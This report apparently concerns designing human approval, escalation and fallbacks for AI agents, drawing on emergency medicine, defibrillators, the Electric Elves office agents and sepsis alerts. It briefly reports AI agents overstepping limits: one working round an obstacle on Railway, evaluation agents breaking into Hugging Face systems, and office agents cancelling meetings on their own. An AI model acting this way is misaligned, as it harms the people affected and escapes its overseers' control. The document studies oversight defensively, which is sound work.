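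The best prompt in that study quoted the user's restriction, named the exact action and stated its combined effect with the earlier steps. Compared with a plain prompt, it raised the detection rate from 45% to 76% and the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds. It also raised refusals of legitimate requests from 8% to 14%. A complete log in time order did nearly as well, with a detection rate of 68%, and the study was too small to establish that the better layout helped beyond the extra information. Many real prompts offer neither this kind of summary nor a complete log. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of the 290 reports it examined partly to user review. In 80 of them the user had allowed everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files.

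A sensible approach is to require approval for the plan and again for each irreversible action within it. The request for each action should show the actual target, because the plan could not specify it.

### Approval beforehand or review afterwards

Reviewing an action afterwards avoids the delay but prevents only the harm that people can still undo. Let $h$ be the share of the loss that remains after they have undone what they can. If reviewers are equally good at both kinds of review, approval beforehand is better when

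$$p\,d\,h\,L > c\,(q + r)$$

The left side is the extra loss that an earlier check prevents, and the right side is the loss from waiting for that check. Neither side counts wrong refusals, which strengthen the case for later review. An expense claim has a small $h$, because an accountant can correct it next month. An email to a customer has an $h$ close to 1, because nobody can take it back once the customer has read it.

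Reviewers may do better afterwards, when they can see what the action did, but someone has to look soon enough to undo it. Wu, Chen and colleagues also tested a system that showed the agent its file changes after each command and left the agent to undo any damage. In 36 of 102 dangerous tasks, the agent never undid anything, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm. On the larger set of tasks, 21.2% ended in harm with this system and 19.7% with no approval, partly because nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it out. Later review therefore needs a named reviewer, a deadline that falls while people can still undo the action, and an undo procedure that someone has tested.

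### The restart and the deletion

The restart passes the cost test only when a reviewer is readily available. In the invented test results, a three-minute review stops 72% of wrong restarts, which saves an average of £360 a request (0.05 × 0.72 × £10,000). Suppose the reviewer's time costs £1 a minute and the reviewer refuses 10% of good restarts, at a cost of £500 each. The table adds these costs to the £40 for each minute of outage.

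| | Two-minute wait at midday | 20-minute wait at night |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented | £360 | £360 |
| Outage during the wait and the review | £200 | £920 |
| Reviewer's time | £3 | £3 |
| Good restarts refused | £48 | £48 |
| Net benefit of the gate | £109 | –£611 |

The gate breaks even at a wait of about 4.7 minutes, compared with six minutes in the earlier calculation, which counted only the cost of delay. Reviewing the restart afterwards would not help either, because the orders would already be lost.

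An automatic check would respond in time at night, but the company would have to test it on its own restarts first. In Ji and colleagues' restart tasks, auto mode blocked 13 of 40 safe actions and only one of four unsafe ones. At those rates, it would prevent £125 of loss per request and cost £154 in refused restarts. Four unsafe actions are far too few to give a reliable detection rate, and newer versions may do much better. If the check instead matched the 83% detection rate and 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured on its own staff's work, it would prevent £415 of loss per request and cost £2.

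The database deletion should wait for a person's approval. Suppose that 2% of proposed deletions are wrong and that each wrong one costs £200,000, so the expected loss without review is £4,000 per proposed deletion. Suppose also that storage costs £300 a month. Reviewing a request then costs £219: £180 for three hours of the reviewer's time, £10 for a day's delay, and about £29 in extra storage if the reviewer refuses one good deletion in ten. Review pays for itself if it catches at least 5.5% of wrong deletions, which even a reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would do. That reviewer would reduce the expected loss only to about £3,460, whereas one who stops 90% of wrong deletions would reduce it to £400.

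The company should therefore use the 30 days it has. The request can name the database, list the programs that have read from it recently, quote the legal rule on keeping its records and show when somebody last restored a backup. An automatic check can run first and send any problems it finds to the reviewer. If the deleted data also stay recoverable for some weeks, as on Railway after its change, people have more time to catch mistakes the reviewer missed.

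## Authorising urgent actions in advance

Reviewing an account lock takes 15 minutes and an intruder needs only two, so people have to review the action before the break-in starts. Emergency medicine has worked this way for decades. A physician writes standing orders, which set out what a paramedic may do for defined conditions without asking. For other treatments, the paramedic calls a physician or a specially trained nurse at a hospital.

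### Which treatments need a call

A standing order can be short. Shared Health Manitoba's *M03.1* (2023) lets paramedics above a certain grade give morphine for moderate to severe pain. It rules out patients with an allergy, a serious head injury, weak breathing or uncorrected low blood pressure. It sets the dose by body weight and caps each injection into a muscle at 10 milligrams.

Under the Los Angeles County Department of Health Services' *Base Contact Requirements* (2025), when a paramedic must call depends partly on urgency. Some treatments need no call, some need one while treatment is starting, and others need one first. For cardioversion, an electric shock that resets a racing heart, the rule depends on the patient's circulation. If it is failing, the paramedic gives the shock and calls at the same time. If blood is still flowing well, the patient can wait for an answer, so the paramedic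 must call first. A paramedic must also call when it is unclear which protocol applies.

### What a call to the physician adds

In the 1980s, physicians sometimes directed paramedics step by step over the radio, according to a history from the trade publisher HMP Global Learning Network. Researchers then compared this with standing orders, but most of their studies are 25 to 40 years old, and ambulance services have changed a lot since.

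*On-line medical command in theory and practice* (Erder, Davidson and Cheney, 1989) compared patients treated with and without physician contact in a service that required such contact for a broad range of cases. *The Impact of Standing Orders on Medication and Skill Selection, Paramedic Assessment* (Pointer, Osur and colleagues) studied three six-week periods in Alameda County, California, each with a different level of hospital control. *Effect of standing orders on paramedic scene time for trauma patients* (Gratton, Bethke and colleagues, 1991) compared 87 unstable patients treated before standing orders with 110 treated afterwards. *Online Medical Control Versus Protocol-Based Prehospital Care* (Rottman, 1997) followed 287 patients whose paramedics took radio direction from nurses, then 294 whose paramedics used written protocols.

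| Study | Extra time with contact | Treatment and patients |
|---|---|---|
| Erder and colleagues | 8 minutes | Physicians departed from the protocol in 3.7% of calls. 5.5% of patients improved with contact and 3.2% without, which could be chance |
| Pointer and colleagues | 5 minutes, from an earlier report | No difference in hospital outcomes. Paramedics gave fewer drugs and drips in non-critical cases under standing orders |
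| Gratton and colleagues | None (an average of 15.3 minutes at the scene before standing orders and 15.1 after) | Similar numbers of procedures |
| Rottman | 1 minute | 7.4% of treatment decisions were inappropriate with contact and 5.1% without |

None of these studies assigned patients at random. The eight-minute difference that Erder and colleagues found may partly reflect sicker patients. Gratton and colleagues had a 92% chance of detecting a two-minute difference but found none. If contact caused all eight minutes, the service spent about 216 extra minutes at the scene for each call in which a physician departed from the protocol.

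Two other studies counted how often physicians contributed anything. *Comparison of Interventions in Prehospital Care by Standing Orders Versus Interventions Ordered* (Holliman, Wuerz and colleagues, 1994) examined 1,008 paramedic reports. Physicians gave orders in 14.2% of cases, and about a third of their orders repeated what the standing orders allowed or required. In 6.1% of cases, they ordered something potentially useful that the paramedic had not done or the standing orders did not specify. The error rate was 0.6% for paramedics and 1.8% for physicians, though physicians could not see the patient and may have received the harder questions.

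In *On-line Medical Direction*, Wuerz, Swope and colleagues (1995) found that physicians gave orders in 19% of 245 cases. Each call took about four minutes, a third of the time available for treatment before the patient reached hospital. The first study recommended fewer calls, while the second, with similar figures, concluded that they had an important role. Which conclusion is right depends largely on how much the physicians' occasional orders help patients, but neither study measured their effect on patients' outcomes.

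Ambulance crews now call physicians much less often. *Retrospective Analysis of Emergency Medical Services (EMS) Physician Medical Control Calls* (Rai, Tennyson and Marshall, 2020) analysed 519 calls from 2016 and estimated that crews sought a physician in under 1% of responses. The calls averaged three minutes. Nearly a third concerned patients who refused care, and the physician might have to judge whether they were fit to decide. Physicians spoke directly to 48 of these patients and persuaded five to accept care.

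Recent research has not settled whether standing orders work as well as remote advice from a physician. Rai and colleagues still cite studies from the 1990s as evidence that standing orders are faster and at least as good. A systematic review, *Decision Support Capabilities of Telemedicine in Emergency Prehospital Care*, warns of missing data and confounding in the research on remote advice. The randomised trial *Telemedical support for prehospital emergency medical service in severe emergencies* found similar results after hospital admission with remote and conventional physician support, but did not compare either with standing orders alone.

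Requiring a call does not guarantee that anyone makes it. *Feasibility and acceptability of pediatric expert teleconsultation during critical ambulance transports* simulated ambulance journeys and found that paramedics with the usual equipment tried to reach a physician in only 17 of 36 cases. Ten of the other 19 cases involved cardiac or respiratory arrest, when the paramedics had the most to do. Most attempts in the experiment got through within 30 seconds, so slow connections are unlikely to fully explain why paramedics didn't call.

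### Machines that act within seconds

An automated external defibrillator gives an electric shock to someone whose heart has stopped pumping. A bystander sticks two pads on the person's chest, and the device analyses the heart's rhythm. It allows a shock only for certain rhythms, mainly ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers without moving blood. Without resuscitation, the chance of survival falls by roughly a tenth with each minute of delay.

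With a semi-automatic defibrillator, the bystander presses a button to give the shock. A fully automatic one warns everyone to stand clear, then gives the shock itself. The button lets the bystander confirm that nobody is touching the patient, which a person can see in a second. It doesn't serve as a check on the diagnosis, because most bystanders cannot read a heart trace. The European Resuscitation Council's 2010 guidelines cite a study with training dummies in which untrained nursing students made fewer safety errors with the fully automatic version. They add that no data from real patients showed whether this would hold in practice.

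Experts checked the defibrillator's diagnosis beforehand. The American Heart Association's 1997 recommendations call for tests on recorded heart rhythms. The device should recognise more than 90% of at least 200 samples of clear ventricular fibrillation, and withhold a shock from more than 99% of at least 100 normal rhythms. Bystanders further limit when it can give a shock by using it only on someone who is unresponsive and not breathing normally.

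An implanted defibrillator watches the heart continuously and can shock a patient who is alone or unconscious. A physician sets in advance how fast the heart must beat, and for how long, before the device responds. *Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shocks in MADIT II* (Daubert et al., 2008) reports that 83 of 719 patients (11.5%) received at least one inappropriate shock, and that 31% of all shock episodes were inappropriate. The usual cause was a fast but less dangerous rhythm. Such shocks are painful and frightening. Patients who had them were more likely to die, though their underlying heart disease may explain some or all of that difference.

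Changing the trigger removed most of these errors. *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming* (Moss et al., 2012) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three settings. The conventional setting treated heart rates from 170 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds. The second treated only rates of 200 or more, and the third waited 60 seconds at rates from 170 to 199, with shorter delays for faster rhythms. Over an average of 1.4 years, 20% of patients with the conventional setting received inappropriate treatment, which includes painless pacing as well as shocks, compared with 4% and 5% with the other two. About 3% of patients with the higher threshold died, compared with 7% with the conventional setting. The setting that responded fastest was not the safest, because many fast rhythms stop by themselves.

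### What makes advance permission defensible

These examples suggest that advance authorisation needs a narrow trigger that people can check, one permitted action, tested error rates, an expiry date and a review of every use. Each of these safeguards can fail in practice even when it looks sound in writing.

Even a precise trigger can be set off by misleading data. In 2007, Medtronic stopped selling a type of defibrillator wire that was prone to fracture, because a broken wire could produce electrical noise that the device could misread as a dangerous heart rhythm. An employee's VPN can make a login from home appear to come from abroad. An intruder may also learn the rule and avoid triggering it, or trigger it deliberately to lock out the security team.

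An action can have more effects than its name implies. For example, locking an account may also stop the payroll program that runs under it. Repeating a small action can also have a large effect, so an agent's permission needs a limit on how often it can act. For the same reason, Los Angeles paramedics must call before exceeding a protocol's maximum dose.

Measuring error rates requires large tests because real emergencies are rare. *Implementation of standing field treatment protocols in an urban EMS system* (Eckstein, 2001) covers the first 21 days of standing protocols in Los Angeles. Paramedics used them in 2,177 incidents, and hospitals supplied outcomes for 1,450. Three patients received incorrect treatment and two received an unnecessary drug, without complications. These results are reassuring, but outcomes are missing for a third of the incidents.

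Suppose engineers test the account lock by replaying 3,000 ordinary logins, and the trigger never fires. The actual false-alarm rate could still plausibly be one in a thousand, which would mean 600 mistaken locks a year if there are 600,000 logins. Replaying a whole year of logins takes little effort and gives a much better estimate.

The company then has to decide how many wrong locks it can accept. Let $v$ be the share of alarms that are real, $H$ the harm a correct action prevents and $M$ the harm a mistaken one causes. Acting on the alarm is better than doing nothing when

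$$vH > (1-v)M$$

Suppose the trigger catches five break-ins a year but also fires on 60 legitimate logins, so only one lock in 13 is correct. If each theft would cost £100,000 and each wrong lock wastes £50 of work, the locks still prevent £500,000 of losses a year and waste only £3,000 of work. The same share of wrong shocks would be unacceptable in a defibrillator, because nobody can undo a shock.

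An expiry date works only if it is enforced. Monterey County EMS's *Hospital Communications* (2024) has a review date in June 2027, but a review date does not by itself end a policy. A harness can block the use of an expired permission, but the company must renew the permission in time or the agent may lack it during a break-in. The permission should also end when the agent changes. Orange County EMS's *ALS Base Contact* (2023) allows only accredited paramedics on duty with an approved ambulance provider to use standing orders. The equivalent for an agent is a permission that covers only the version engineers tested.

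Keeping permissions current takes ongoing work. Devanarayan, Sena and Johnson (2025), in *Characterization and Application of Statewide Emergency Medical Services Advanced Life Support Protocols*, counted 804 protocols in the nine US states with mandatory statewide protocols, an average of about 89 per state.

Review afterwards depends on good records. Tuolumne County paramedics who give a treatment without a required order must file an *Advanced Life Support without Base Hospital Contact Report Form* within 24 hours. On a similar form from Orange County EMS, the hospital states whether the treatment was appropriate and what should change. In Eckstein's study, however, paramedics often failed to record how patients responded to a drug (45%) or to attach the heart trace (40%), so a reviewer would have lacked important evidence. Reviewing every use also misses emergencies in which the trigger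 should have fired but did not. The company has to look for those among break-ins it discovers by other means.

### A model authorisation for the account lock

The figures in this authorisation are invented, and a company would replace them with its own test results.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Who may act | The tested version of the cloud-operations agent, through the harness |
| Trigger | The login system and database monitor report three facts about one session: the device is new to the account, the employee could not have travelled there since the last login, and the session has requested customer records |
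| Excluded accounts | Emergency administrator accounts and accounts that run automated jobs |
| Permitted action | End the account's sessions and block new ones, for at most three accounts an hour. Change or delete nothing else |
| Duration | Until a security engineer decides, or four hours at most. After that, the employee can return once the help desk has confirmed their identity |
| Notification | Immediately alert the on-call security engineer and phone the employee, giving the three facts, the time of the lock and the way to undo it |
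| Undo | An on-call administrator can unlock the account in one minute, using a login the agent cannot lock. The team tests this monthly |
| Test results | 60 false alarms in a year of 600,000 replayed logins; 42 of 50 staged break-ins caught |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or as soon as anyone changes the model, the trigger or the login system |
| Review | An engineer who did not write the rule examines every lock by the next working day. More than ten wrong locks in a month suspend the permission and alert its owner |

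The notification goes by phone because an intruder may be reading the employee's email. The lock ends with an identity check because lifting it after four hours without one would let the intruder back in. Reviewing 65 locks a year at 15 minutes each takes about 16 hours. The test results predict five wrong locks a month, so chance alone would produce more than ten in a month only about once every 70 months.

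The trigger detected 42 of the 50 staged break-ins, which is compatible with a true detection rate between 71% and 93%. It would also miss an intruder using the employee's own laptop, so the company still needs other defences.

### When the trigger depends on judgement

The harness can check this whole trigger without an AI model, and an ordinary program could carry out the lock. But companies use agents largely for situations that nobody has reduced to three facts. An agent might notice that an employee's messages have changed in tone, a colleague has reported a strange phone call and someone has requested unusual files. Together these may be good evidence of a break-in, but no engineer could have listed the combination beforehand.

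Paramedics use open-ended judgement too, for example when deciding whether a patient has "moderate to severe pain". Rottman found that paramedics' and emergency physicians' diagnoses agreed completely in only 77% to 78% of cases. But paramedics have trained for a known range of conditions, can examine the patient and must call when the right protocol is unclear. An agent may not recognise that a situation is unclear, and an intruder can plant evidence to mislead it.

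Testing the agent's judgement as a whole helps only if the test cases resemble the emergencies it will meet. Claude Code's automatic check missed far more unsafe actions in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks than in Anthropic's own tests. A defibrillator's designers can collect recordings of the rhythms it has to recognise, but nobody has comparable examples of every form a break-in might take.

The company can still let the agent use its judgement to take a milder action. If the agent suspects a break-in but not all three facts are present, it could ask the employee to confirm their identity again, or slow large downloads while it alerts an engineer. A mistake would take up a minute or two of an employee's time, and the delay would give the engineer more time to decide whether to lock the account.

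## Escalating to a person and planning for no answer

An agent that slows a suspicious download while it alerts an engineer needs a plan in case the engineer doesn't answer. Somebody has to decide beforehand which situations require a person, how long the agent should wait, and what it should do if nobody answers in that time.

### When an agent should ask

Early methods for handing decisions from software to people mostly relied on one trigger each. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes some that asked a person when the software was uncertain, others when a mistake could do serious harm, and others when the software could not decide. One trigger is not enough for the cloud-operations agent. If it asked only when uncertain, it would ask engineers about the wording of log summaries but could still delete the wrong database when it was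 confident.

| Trigger | How the harness can detect it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The action is irreversible | The company's table of actions marks it as such | Deleting a database that has no recent backup |
| The agent is uncertain | The model reports low confidence, or its answer changes when the harness repeats the question | The logs fit both a memory fault and an attack |
| The situation is new | The records show no earlier approval of this command on this type of system | Restarting a type of server the company installed yesterday |
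| The agent has reached a limit | A counter | A third restart within an hour |

Irreversibility and limits are the most dependable triggers because the harness can check them without relying on the model. Uncertainty is less dependable because a model that makes the same mistake every time will seem certain. Novelty catches some of these mistakes, but every situation is new in some respect, so engineers have to choose which differences should trigger escalation.

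An obstacle should count as a limit too, because an agent may otherwise look for a way round it, as the one on Railway did. *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026) describes a more serious case from July 2026, in which agents from an internal OpenAI security evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's security team took three days to realise that its own agents were responsible. Some triggers therefore have to work without the agent's cooperation.

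### The Electric Elves

Electric Elves was a system of office agents that ten people in a research group at the University of Southern California used from June to December 2000. Each user had an agent called Friday, which tracked the user's location, ordered lunch and told colleagues if the user would be late for a meeting. Users generally knew better than Friday whether they would be on time, but constant questions would have annoyed them, so Friday learned from each user's earlier choices when to decide alone and when to ask.

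In the first version, Friday waited indefinitely for its user to answer, while colleagues waited in the meeting room to hear from it. The researchers then added a time limit, so that Friday acted alone if the user had not answered within five minutes. This worked better but led to new failures. After time-outs, Pynadath's agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

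The agent had asked for help because it was likely to get the decisions wrong, and the time limit returned them to it. Two other failures had different causes. One Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

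### How long to wait

Scerri and colleagues' remedy was to plan a whole sequence of actions in advance. Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting if no answer came, ask again, and finally decide alone. They compared sequences by how good a decision the person or the agent would make, how long the person would likely take to respond, the harm from waiting, and the disruption from a postponement.

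The simplest case has no postponement. Let $Q_H$ be the quality of the person's decision and $Q_A$ the quality of the agent's, both on one scale that includes the cost of mistakes. Let $W(t)$ be the total cost of waiting $t$ minutes. Suppose that the person answers at a constant rate $\lambda$, so that the mean response time is $1/\lambda$. If the agent waits until time $\tau$ and then decides alone, the expected score is

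$$E(\tau) = \int_0^{\tau} \lambda e^{-\lambda t}\,\bigl(Q_H - W(t)\bigr)\,dt + e^{-\lambda \tau}\bigl(Q_A - W(\tau)\bigr)$$

The integral covers answers that arrive before $\tau$, and the last term covers the case where no answer arrives. Differentiating gives the effect of waiting slightly longer:

$$\frac{dE}{d\tau} = e^{-\lambda \tau}\bigl[\lambda (Q_H - Q_A) - W'(\tau)\bigr]$$

The agent should keep waiting as long as this is positive, which means as long as

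$$\lambda (Q_H - Q_A) > W'(t)$$

The left side is the response rate multiplied by the quality gained from the person, and the right side is the loss from waiting one more minute.

Suppose that the person's decision is worth 100 points and the agent's 60, that the mean response time is ten minutes, and that waiting $t$ minutes loses $0.2t^2$ points. Another minute of waiting gains an expected 0.1 × 40 = 4 points and loses $0.4t$ points. The loss reaches 4 points after ten minutes, so the agent should then decide alone.

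| Longest wait before the agent acts | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| 5 minutes | 72.1 |
| 10 minutes | 74.7 |
| 20 minutes | 70.8 |
| No limit | 60 |

Waiting without limit is no better here than never asking. A five-minute limit does almost as well as the best one, but only because the agent's decision is fairly good. If that decision were worth 10 points instead of 60, the best limit would be 22.5 minutes and would score 64.2, while a five-minute limit would score 41.8. Scerri and colleagues likewise found that Friday's five-minute rule worked well for decisions the agent made about as well as its user, but badly when the user's decision was ten times as good.

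An agent has reason to stop waiting sooner when the person it asks is usually slow to respond. Friday's users took an average of five minutes to answer a question on their office computer and an hour on a handheld device. If the mean response time in the original example is an hour, the agent should wait less than two minutes, and asking adds less than one point to its score.

More strangely, the rule can keep the agent waiting indefinitely when every minute costs the same, as in the restart example. A check there is worth £400 and each minute of outage costs £40. If the engineer's mean response time is under ten minutes and the response rate is constant, another minute of waiting is worthwhile however long the agent has already waited. The money already lost does not matter, because the agent cannot recover it by acting now.

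Silence is evidence that nobody is there. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the engineer is awake and will finish the review in five minutes on average, and a 20% chance that they are asleep and will not answer. After about seven minutes of silence, the chance that they are awake has fallen to 50%. Another minute of waiting is then worth £40, which is also what it costs, so the agent should move to its fallback.

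### Buying time

A postponement temporarily reduces the harm caused by waiting. Friday could move a meeting back 15 minutes, which inconvenienced the other participants less than sitting in a room without news. A cloud-operations agent could send customers to a spare server while the broken one waits for a reviewer, or hold an email in the outbox. Stock exchanges halt trading partly for the same reason.

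In the worked example, suppose that postponing after ten minutes resets the penalty for waiting to zero. Waiting for up to another ten minutes is then worth 14.7 points more than acting at once, so postponing is worthwhile if its own penalty is less than 14.7 points. But if the response rate and the penalty for postponing stay constant, an agent that finds it worthwhile to postpone once will keep postponing every ten minutes forever, much like the one that moved its meeting almost 50 times. The later version of Friday gave each delay a larger penalty than the last and could make at most three. It also planned ahead, so it could choose one long delay over many short ones.

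Postponements help most when the person is moderately likely to answer, because someone who answers quickly doesn't need the extra time and someone out of reach won't use it. In Scerri and colleagues' model of a small meeting with the user in the office, acting at once scored 14.8, waiting without limit scored –277, asking and then acting scored 41.9, and asking, postponing and then acting scored 42.05. When the user was away from the department, adding the postponement lowered the score from 31.4 to 28.0.

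The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months. After the planned sequences replaced the fixed time limit, none of the serious failures recurred, and most of the remaining mistakes involved asking a few minutes too early. Users could also forbid Friday from acting alone in particular situations, such as the last five minutes before a meeting. However, the researchers were among the users, and they did not run the old and new versions side by side. Some users also started arriving a minute or two early in case the agent decided they were late.

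Not every decision needs such elaborate planning. Friday also chose a speaker for the research meeting by collecting bids from the group. The costs and response times for this task hardly changed from week to week, so Scerri and colleagues found that they could replace the planning software with three lines of code that made Friday ask the group leader and then act after a set time. A company can also set one waiting time for each type of action, but it may need different times for day and night.

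### How quickly hospital staff answer alerts

The stopping rule depends on how quickly people respond, which hospitals have measured for sepsis alerts. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients need antibiotics quickly. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, scans patients' records for signs of sepsis and prompts a clinician to judge whether the patient has it.

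*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports on 31,591 TREWS alerts at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. The response rate fell after the first hour. Of the alerts still unanswered then, clinicians evaluated only about 43% in the next two hours, compared with the 78% expected if the first hour's rate had continued. A plan based on the average response time would therefore wait too long for people who are not going to answer.

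Clinicians were less likely to respond in time after a day with many alerts, and some of their responses were wrong. They confirmed only 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients whom researchers later identified as having sepsis, and they were more likely to dismiss a correct alert in the evening or at night.

Patients did better when clinicians responded quickly. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than when they dismissed the alert or did not evaluate it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* also describes lower mortality in a TREWS study of 6,877 patients with sepsis. But these studies did not assign fast and slow responses at random. A doctor may confirm an alert quickly because the patient obviously has sepsis, and would have ordered antibiotics early anyway.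 Clinicians did dismiss more correct alerts when the usual symptoms were missing. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences between patients, but not for everything a doctor notices at the bedside.

Randomised trials avoid this problem, but their results are less clear. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) combined seven randomised studies covering 3,409 patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the result was compatible with anything from a 40% reduction to an 18% increase. In the four studies that measured it, patients received antibiotics only about five minutes sooner. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death. Its range of uncertainty is narrower, but some of its studies were not randomised, so it remains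 unclear whether the alerts caused the reduction.

A much larger randomised trial, SCREEN, appeared after Ein Alshaeba and colleagues finished their search. It covered 60,055 admissions to hospital wards in Saudi Arabia between 2019 and 2021. A simple score based on breathing, blood pressure and mental state triggered the alerts, and the wards switched in random order from hidden alerts to visible ones. According to NEJM Journal Watch, each alert went to both the patient's nurse and physician, and the hospitals expected them to acknowledge it. The website Critical Care Reviews reports that nurses did so for 73% of the patients with alerts and physicians for 72%.

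In SCREEN, 3.2% of patients with visible alerts died in hospital, compared with 3.1% of those with hidden alerts. After adjusting for changes over time and differences between wards, the estimated risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts. The adjustment matters a great deal because the trial ran through the Covid-19 pandemic and more of the patients with visible alerts had Covid-19. In the adjusted results, visible alerts were also associated with more cardiac-arrest calls, more new dialysis and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that can spread after antibiotic treatment. Faster escalation can harm patients if it leads to treatment they do not need.

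Whether people respond also depends on whether alerts are usually right. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. A more widely used sepsis model, from the medical software company Epic, produced so many false alarms that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. At one hospital, TREWS alerted only after a sign of organ damage, as clinicians had requested. The delay should make alerts more credible, but it leaves less time for treatment.

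Prescription alerts are another comparison. They warn a doctor about an allergy, a high dose or a dangerous combination of drugs, and the doctor can override them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts across 23 studies, which were not limited to emergency departments. Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate.

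Few researchers have studied overrides in emergency departments, and the rates there are not always high. In the Saudi data in *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, emergency physicians overrode only 22% of medication alerts. Overrides may also be justified. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts for patients with emergency triage scores and judged only 7.3% clinically relevant. The sample came from 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so a larger share of all alerts may be relevant. If a company's engineers dismiss most escalations, it should check whether the requests were worth sending before it blames the engineers.

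### When nobody answers

Even at the hospitals using TREWS, more than a quarter of alerts had no answer after three hours. An agent therefore needs a fallback for every request.

| Fallback | When it is suitable | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Waiting does little harm | Harm is already growing, or the agent stops halfway through a change |
| Act | Delay costs more than a possible mistake, and someone authorised the action beforehand | Silence becomes a way to get approval |
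| Take a smaller, reversible step | The step limits the harm until someone can decide | The harm resumes if still nobody answers |
| Pass to a second person | Someone else can judge the request in time | The same problem makes both people unreachable |

Refusing is the right fallback for the database deletion, because another month's storage costs little, but a poor one for the server that fails at 3:47 in the morning. If the agent refuses to restart the server and an engineer arrives five hours later, the outage costs £12,000. Restarting without review has an expected loss of £500, since one proposal in twenty is wrong and a wrong restart costs £10,000. Refusing can also be dangerous partway through a task. If the agent has moved half of a company's customers to a new database when its question goes unanswered, stopping may leave orders split between two systems. The harness should send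 the question to a person before the move begins, or the agent should have a tested way to return to the old database.

If an agent can act when nobody answers, an attacker could wait until night, when nobody is likely to object, and an unsure reviewer could let the time run out to avoid responsibility. The harness should therefore let the agent act after silence only if the action already meets the conditions for advance authorisation.

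Hospitals have tried alerting a second person automatically. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which software flagged one group's records and also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The study tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so the pharmacist's separate contribution is unknown. The same review describes a randomised trial of an AI sepsis alert in Thailand, where the median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. Times there were already short, which left less room for improvement.

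A hospital can also send the request straight to a team whose job is to respond. In *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, Cheng (2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues in which an AI alert automatically called the hospital's rapid response team. Fewer patients died after the change, though the team received more calls. The study found an association, so other changes at the hospital may explain some of the drop in deaths.

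### No answer during a suspected break-in

If an ordinary account meets all three conditions of the model authorisation, refusing to act would be dangerous, because the thefts that locking prevents would do far more harm than the mistaken locks. The agent therefore locks the account first, and the engineer's answer determines only when the employee can use it again.

The authorisation excludes accounts that run automated jobs, so the agent has to escalate those cases. Suppose the account behind the company's billing program logs in from an unfamiliar server at night and requests customer records. An engineer may have moved the program, and only one in 100 such alarms is real. Locking the account would ruin the night's billing run and cost £20,000. The harness could instead pause the account's access to customer records for an hour, which would cost £200 in delayed work. The pause would extend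 the time available for a 15-minute review from two minutes to an hour.

The figures below assume that each engineer has an 80% chance of answering and finishing the review within the hour, and that an engineer who does so makes the right decision. If no engineer finishes the review in that time, the session resumes.

| Response to the alarm | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the session running | £1,000 |
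| Lock the account | £20,000 |
| Pause for an hour and phone one engineer | £400 |
| Pause for an hour and phone a second engineer after ten minutes | £240 |

Phoning the second engineer cuts the chance of no answer from 20% to 4%, but only if the two are unreachable for unrelated reasons. If both rely on the same failed phone network, phoning the second doesn't help. With these figures, letting the session resume after an hour has an expected loss of £1,000, compared with £20,000 for locking it. Locking would be the better final step if more than one in five alarms were real.

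The engineer who answers may have just woken up, so the message should contain what they need to decide. It has to identify the exact action and target, the evidence, what is still unknown, and the harm from each possible mistake. It also needs the deadline, the latest time to start the review, and the fallback.

> **Possible break-in on the billing account. A decision is needed by 03:10, and the review needs to start by 02:55.**
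>
> **What happened:** At 02:10 the account logged in from server K7 and requested all customer records. Billing normally runs on server B4. The change log has no record of a move.
>
> **Already done:** Access to customer records is paused until 03:10. Billing can resume without loss until then.
>
> **Decision:** Lock the account or lift the pause.
>
> **If the lock is a mistake:** Tonight's billing run fails, costing £20,000.
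>
> **If lifting the pause is a mistake:** An intruder can copy the customer records within two minutes.
>
> **If nobody decides:** The second on-call engineer gets a call at 02:20. The pause ends at 03:10 and the session resumes.

As with grading, the harness should take the deadline and the fallback from the company's table. The message also needs an "I am looking at this" button, separate from the decision. Scerri and colleagues point out that an agent that asks by email may not be able to detect whether anyone has read the message. Pressing the button signals to the harness that an engineer is awake and working on the request, which can justify a longer pause.

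## Limiting losses when an agent acts faster than anyone can react

Even an engineer who answers within minutes may be too late if an agent is repeating a mistake several times a second. The company therefore has to limit the damage in advance. The most it can lose before someone stops the agent is

$$\text{worst loss} = \text{actions per second} \times \text{loss per action} \times (t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

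The three times are how many seconds people take to notice the problem, decide what to do and make the agent stop.

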